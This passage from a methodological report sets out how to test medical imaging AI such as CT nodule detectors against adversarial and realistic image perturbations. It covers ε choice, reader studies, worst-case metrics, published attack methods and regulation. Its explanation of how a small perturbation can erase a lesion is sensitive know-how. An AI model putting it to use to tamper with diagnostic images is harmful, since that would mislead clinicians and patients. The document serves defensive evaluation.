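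Bit depth sets the smallest change that a file can hold. CT files usually store values in whole HU, and in a 1,500 HU lung window one HU is 0.17/255. A network that reads HU directly would receive that change, but conversion to 8 bits would usually round it away. An ε of "4 grey levels" is 257 times smaller on a 16-bit scale than on an 8-bit one.

The safest approach is to apply every change to the scanner's output file, run the product's whole pipeline on it, and report the size of the change both in the file and at the network's input. A white-box attack then also has to calculate gradients through the preprocessing, which requires a smooth approximation of steps such as rounding.

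### Security: what a reader or a file check would miss

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate a model's output and could alter its input undetected. If so, the evaluator has to work out where an attacker could intervene and who would check the image afterwards.

If the software verifies a digital signature from the scanner, the evaluator needs to test whether the software rejects altered files, and this test doesn't use ε. Limiting ε based on visibility makes sense only when somebody looks at the image.

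Bortsova and colleagues chose their limit by eye, but they think a blinded study with medical experts would be the best method. In a simple version, a radiologist sees 100 pairs of images and picks the altered one in each. Someone guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high suggests the change is visible. The evaluator would repeat this at several values of ε for each type of image. If the auditor would never see the original in practice, the study should show one image at a time, which will probably permit a larger ε.

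A change can be hard to see and still remove a finding. An attacker can erase a contrast of up to 2ε by brightening a dark lesion and darkening the tissue around it by ε each. In an 80 HU brain window, an ε of 8/255 is 2.5 HU, enough to erase a lesion 5 HU darker than its surroundings. A model that then reports no lesion is not clearly wrong, so ε should stay below half the contrast of the subtlest finding the model is supposed to detect.

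The attack also has to account for any defences. If a detector screens images for tampering, for example, the evaluator should search for changes that produce a wrong diagnosis without setting off the detector. Bortsova and colleagues also recommend simulating attackers who know less about the target model, by using substitute models with different architectures, training images and starting weights.

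Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers withhold details of the training data, including the types of scan and the protocols, to stop outsiders from building a good substitute model. This would make clinical testing harder, because a hospital needs those details to judge whether the model was trained on images like its own, as the mammography results from Scotland and Switzerland showed. Bortsova and colleagues do want developers to describe their evaluation data, which would help if the description named each scanner model and software version.

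### Sensitivity: accuracy over a range of epsilon

Results at a single ε can mislead even when the attack works well. Adversarial training protected Balli and colleagues' CT model observer well at small ε, but above about 0.2 the original and adversarially trained versions behaved similarly. An evaluator who tested only above that level would have missed the benefit at small ε.

For a CT model, an evaluator could report accuracy under attack at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 HU, along with the smallest change that altered the answer for each image. Two control curves would make the result easier to interpret: one for the same perturbations with their values shuffled among the pixels, and one for a uniform offset. If accuracy falls sharply at 2 HU under attack but holds up to 20 HU in both controls, the model has a weakness that neither random noise nor a simple calibration error of that size would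 trigger.

The curves of accuracy against ε can also reveal a faulty test, since accuracy should never rise as ε grows and should approach zero once ε is large enough for the perturbation to replace the image.

### The case for a fixed epsilon

A fixed ε is worth keeping if it allows comparisons between studies. RobustBench can rank defences because it tests every model on the same images, with the same attacks and perturbation limit. If each medical team chose its own ε, readers could not tell whether a new defence was better or had been tested against a weaker attack.

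But results at the same ε are comparable only if the rest of the test is also the same. The 16 chest X-ray studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed used different attacks, network architectures and performance measures. Even with ε fixed, Ghamizi and colleagues' own rankings changed with the test images and the measure. In CT studies that use different windows, the same ε allows different changes in Hounsfield units.

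A medical benchmark could solve this by specifying the files, preprocessing and attacks, with limits in physical units. Until then, an evaluator can include 4/255 and 8/255 as two points on the curve. This takes little extra work and allows comparison with earlier studies, but neither value has any basis as a pass mark for clinical use.

### Clinical reliability: ranges from equipment records

For clinical reliability, the evaluator can replace ε with the settings and faults that change images in practice. The hospital's records supply the ranges.

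| Parameter | Source of the range | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Tube current and voltage in file headers | Add noise with the texture measured on that scanner |
| Kernel | File headers | Reconstruct the raw data with each kernel |
| Offset | Daily water scans | Add a constant before windowing |
| Gain | Scans of test objects with several materials | Multiply all HU values by a constant |
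| Blur | Resolution tests and slice thickness | Reconstruct thicker slices or smooth the image |
| Motion | Log of rejected and repeated scans | Simulate movement in the raw data |

A test should cover both the typical values in the records and the drift that quality-control limits allow before anyone has to act. The records might miss an upgrade that sharpens images without changing the water reading, so the evaluator also needs real images from before and after upgrades.

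Let θ be one combination of settings, and let e(x, θ) be 1 if the model gets patient x wrong at those settings and 0 if it gets the patient right. If P describes how often each combination occurs and Θ is the set of all combinations within the limits, three error rates are useful:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,[e(x,\theta)]$$

$$R_{\text{worst setting}} = \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,[e(x,\theta)]$$

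$$R_{\text{worst per patient}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\theta \in \Theta} e(x,\theta)\big]$$

Suppose three equally common settings each cause errors in a different 5% of patients. The average and worst-setting error rates are both 5%, but the worst-per-patient rate is 15%. The worst-setting rate is the right one to report for calibration faults, because a miscalibrated scanner applies the same fault to every patient. Attack studies normally report the worst-per-patient rate.

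Because only a few parameters vary, the evaluator can try every combination on a coarse grid. This needs no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could test a commercial product this way.

### Searching for the worst realistic image

Some image faults, such as shading, can take too many forms to test on a grid. Researchers have adapted attack methods to search among shading patterns while keeping the change smooth.

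*Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) multiplies chest X-rays by a smooth shading pattern, defined by a polynomial in the pixel coordinates. The attack adjusts the polynomial's coefficients and a slight warping of the coordinates until the diagnosis changes. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) blends brighter and darker copies of retinal photographs in proportions that vary across the picture. In a second version of this attack, each new pixel also depends on neighbouring pixels.

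The table gives success rates against the network used to compute the perturbation and against other networks. The figures for pixel attacks with full access cover only multi-step methods.

| Change | Full access | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, smooth shading | 34–39% | 6–20% |
| Chest X-ray, pixel attacks at 25.5/255 | 94–100% | 0–2.5% |
| Retina, smooth exposure changes | 98–100% | 8–11% |
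| Retina, exposure changes with neighbouring pixels | 99.6–100% | 25–85% |
| Retina, pixel attacks at 32/255 | 100% | 7–63% |

The shading an X-ray machine produces isn't tailored to one network, so the last column is the better guide to accidental faults. It still overstates the danger, because the researchers chose every pattern for its harmful effect. On chest X-rays, smooth changes transferred better than pixel attacks, but on retinal photographs they did not.

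The smooth exposure attack succeeded almost every time, but this is weak evidence about ordinary exposure errors. Cheng and colleagues' search could adjust the blend separately at every pixel and at several levels of detail, whereas a real photograph has one exposure setting and some uneven lighting. The version of the attack that used neighbouring pixels tended to overexpose the photographs. Cheng and colleagues suggested from this that grading is sensitive to exposure and low contrast, which could be tested by simply brightening the photographs.

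*Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2020) came closer to what a clinical evaluator needs. It generated MRI shading from a grid of 16 control points and limited the change in brightness to 30% at any pixel. A pixel value of 200 could therefore change by 60 grey levels, far more than the usual ε allows. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, an attacker restricted to 16 random patterns on an image of this size, 128 × 128 pixels, would need a perturbation 32 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. Smooth patterns are not random, though, and may align much better with what a network has learned about anatomy, so the required perturbation could be smaller.

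Chen and colleagues used the search for training rather than evaluation. They trained a network to outline heart muscle with scans from a single labelled patient. Its Dice score was 0.560 with ordinary random image changes, 0.650 when they added the worst-case shading, and 0.570 when they added adversarial pixel noise instead. They also trained networks only on healthy hearts and tested them on healthy and diseased ones. The average scores were 0.841 with random changes alone, 0.868 with shading added, and 0.853 with pixel noise added. They chose the 30% limit by experiment. An evaluator could use the same method with shading measured on a hospital's own scanners.

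Another approach limits how much the image's texture may change. Radiomics describes an image through measurements of brightness, shape and texture. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) introduced a way of comparing two sets of images by such measurements. A Fréchet distance treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

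In *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026) searched for image changes that would alter a model's output while keeping the Fréchet radiomic distance small. When they limited the distance to 0.05, the changes consistently had little effect on the output. The researchers conclude that requiring realistic radiomic features itself limits what an attack can do. Balli and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since their successful attacks noticeably shifted some texture measurements.

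However, Mahmoud and colleagues' search did not use the model's gradients, and a stronger search might succeed where it failed. The limit also suits security tests better than tests of clinical reliability. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* lists sensitivity to image corruptions among the measure's advantages, so a tight limit on FRD would exclude many of the noisy or blurred scans that a clinic produces. Switching to a sharper CT kernel also changes texture, and a model has to work on those scans too.

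The method in *CoRPA* (2025) changes the disease that an X-ray appears to show. It edits the findings in a radiology report to imitate missed or mistaken ones, then generates an X-ray to match. This may reveal which clinical findings cause a model to make errors, but it doesn't test the effect of image quality.

### What to report

Bortsova and colleagues found no published study of medical image models that stated a threat model. They endorse general advice from Carlini and colleagues (2019) that researchers should define the attacker, adapt the attacks to the defence, try several kinds of attack and describe every parameter. Researchers should also explain any disagreement with earlier work and check that their results make sense. For instance, a multi-step white-box attack should do more damage than a one-step attack.

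For medical images, they add that researchers should tune ε to each image type, state the criterion they used and explain how they judged visibility. Readers should be able to inspect full-size or enlarged examples. Researchers should also vary what the target and substitute models share, such as pretraining, training data or preprocessing, because sharing these helps the attacker.

Ghamizi and colleagues point out that some errors are more harmful than others. Confusing two diseases that need different treatments matters more than confusing two that need the same treatment, but an ordinary success rate weights both errors equally.

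### An illustrative plan for a lung-nodule detector

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to test software that marks lung nodules of 6 mm or more on chest CT. On good scans, the software finds 90% of these nodules, with about one false alarm per scan. The figures in this plan are illustrative. A real evaluator would take the ranges from the hospitals' records and agree on the pass criteria with radiologists before seeing any results.

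| Parameter | Values to test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Usual dose, a quarter of it | Noise up to twice the usual level |
| Kernel | Smooth, standard, sharp | Different texture and edges |
| Offset | −5, 0, +5 HU | Up to 0.9/255 in a 1,500 HU window |
| Gain | −2%, 0, +2% | Up to 16 HU, or 2.7/255, in lung at −800 HU |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm, 2.5 mm | Small nodules become fainter |
| Breathing motion | None, 3 mm | Blurred or doubled edges |

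These values give 216 combinations. Applying them to 200 scans with 300 nodules takes 43,200 detector runs. At 30 seconds each, the runs take 15 days on one graphics card or about two days on eight. The worst of 216 results will look bad partly by chance, so the evaluator repeats the five worst combinations on 200 new scans with another 300 nodules.

Using the same nodules at every setting makes the comparison fairly precise. If a setting makes the detector lose 6% of the nodules and gain 2% it had missed before, the net loss is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The interval would be somewhat wider if many nodules came from the same patients.

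The simulations can't reproduce every difference between scanners, so the plan also includes patient scans from 12 scanners made by four manufacturers, with 100 nodules from each. The detector's threshold stays the same throughout, because resetting it for each scanner would hide the kind of error that occurred in Grampian.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Average over all settings, weighted by how often they occur | Sensitivity falls by no more than 3 points |
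| Each of the five worst combinations | The confidence interval for the loss stays below 10 points, with no more than two false alarms per scan |
| Each of the 12 scanners | The detector finds at least 80 of 100 nodules, with no more than two false alarms per scan |
| 100 altered files | The software rejects them all |
| Attacks from 1 to 50 HU | None; the evaluator reports the curve |

If the detector's true sensitivity were 90% on every scanner, the chance of it finding fewer than 80 nodules on at least one of the 12 would be about 1%. If its sensitivity on one scanner were only 75%, the test would detect the shortfall about 85% of the time.

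Even if the 12 scanners were a random sample, passing on all of them would be compatible with failure on up to 22% of similar machines. The detector would have to pass on 59 scanners to bring that figure below 5%. Checking the detector at each hospital is more practical. Staff could scan a chest phantom with artificial nodules several times before and after every software upgrade, and compare the detector's scores.

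The test with altered files assumes that the hospitals digitally sign their scans. If they don't, the evaluator would attack the detector at the ε taken from a reader study, and the hospitals would have to decide how much weakness to accept.

### What laws, guidance and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for ordinary faults and attacks in high-risk AI systems. One paragraph requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Another requires protection against outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples. A manufacturer that tested only accuracy under attack would leave the first requirement largely unaddressed. Neither paragraph sets an ε or a minimum accuracy.

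These duties do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them are now in force. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) applies the 2028 date to medical devices. It also describes a planned mechanism to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already covers similar ground.

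The law could change again before then. A separate proposal to reform medical device law was before the Parliament and the Council in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). In September, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members test and certify products, so they have an interest in the outcome.

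In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to report performance in relevant subgroups and to plan for monitoring after release. The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and attacks that make a model misread its input. In separate cybersecurity guidance, reissued in June 2025, the agency explains that security needs its own kind of risk assessment because manufacturers can often estimate the probability of an ordinary fault from past data but can't reliably predict attacks that way. It therefore tells them to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The same reasoning supports reporting worst-case performance for security, and both average and worst-case performance for equipment faults.

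The ISO/IEC 24029 standards address the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Proving that a model tolerates every combination of offset and gain within set limits may be more practical than proving it for every possible change to every pixel.

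Balli and colleagues quote the definition of robustness in Part 1, which requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", and point out that nobody can test that. They prefer to call a model robust if a specified range of input changes does not push its performance below a permitted level. The evaluator still has to choose both the range and the level.
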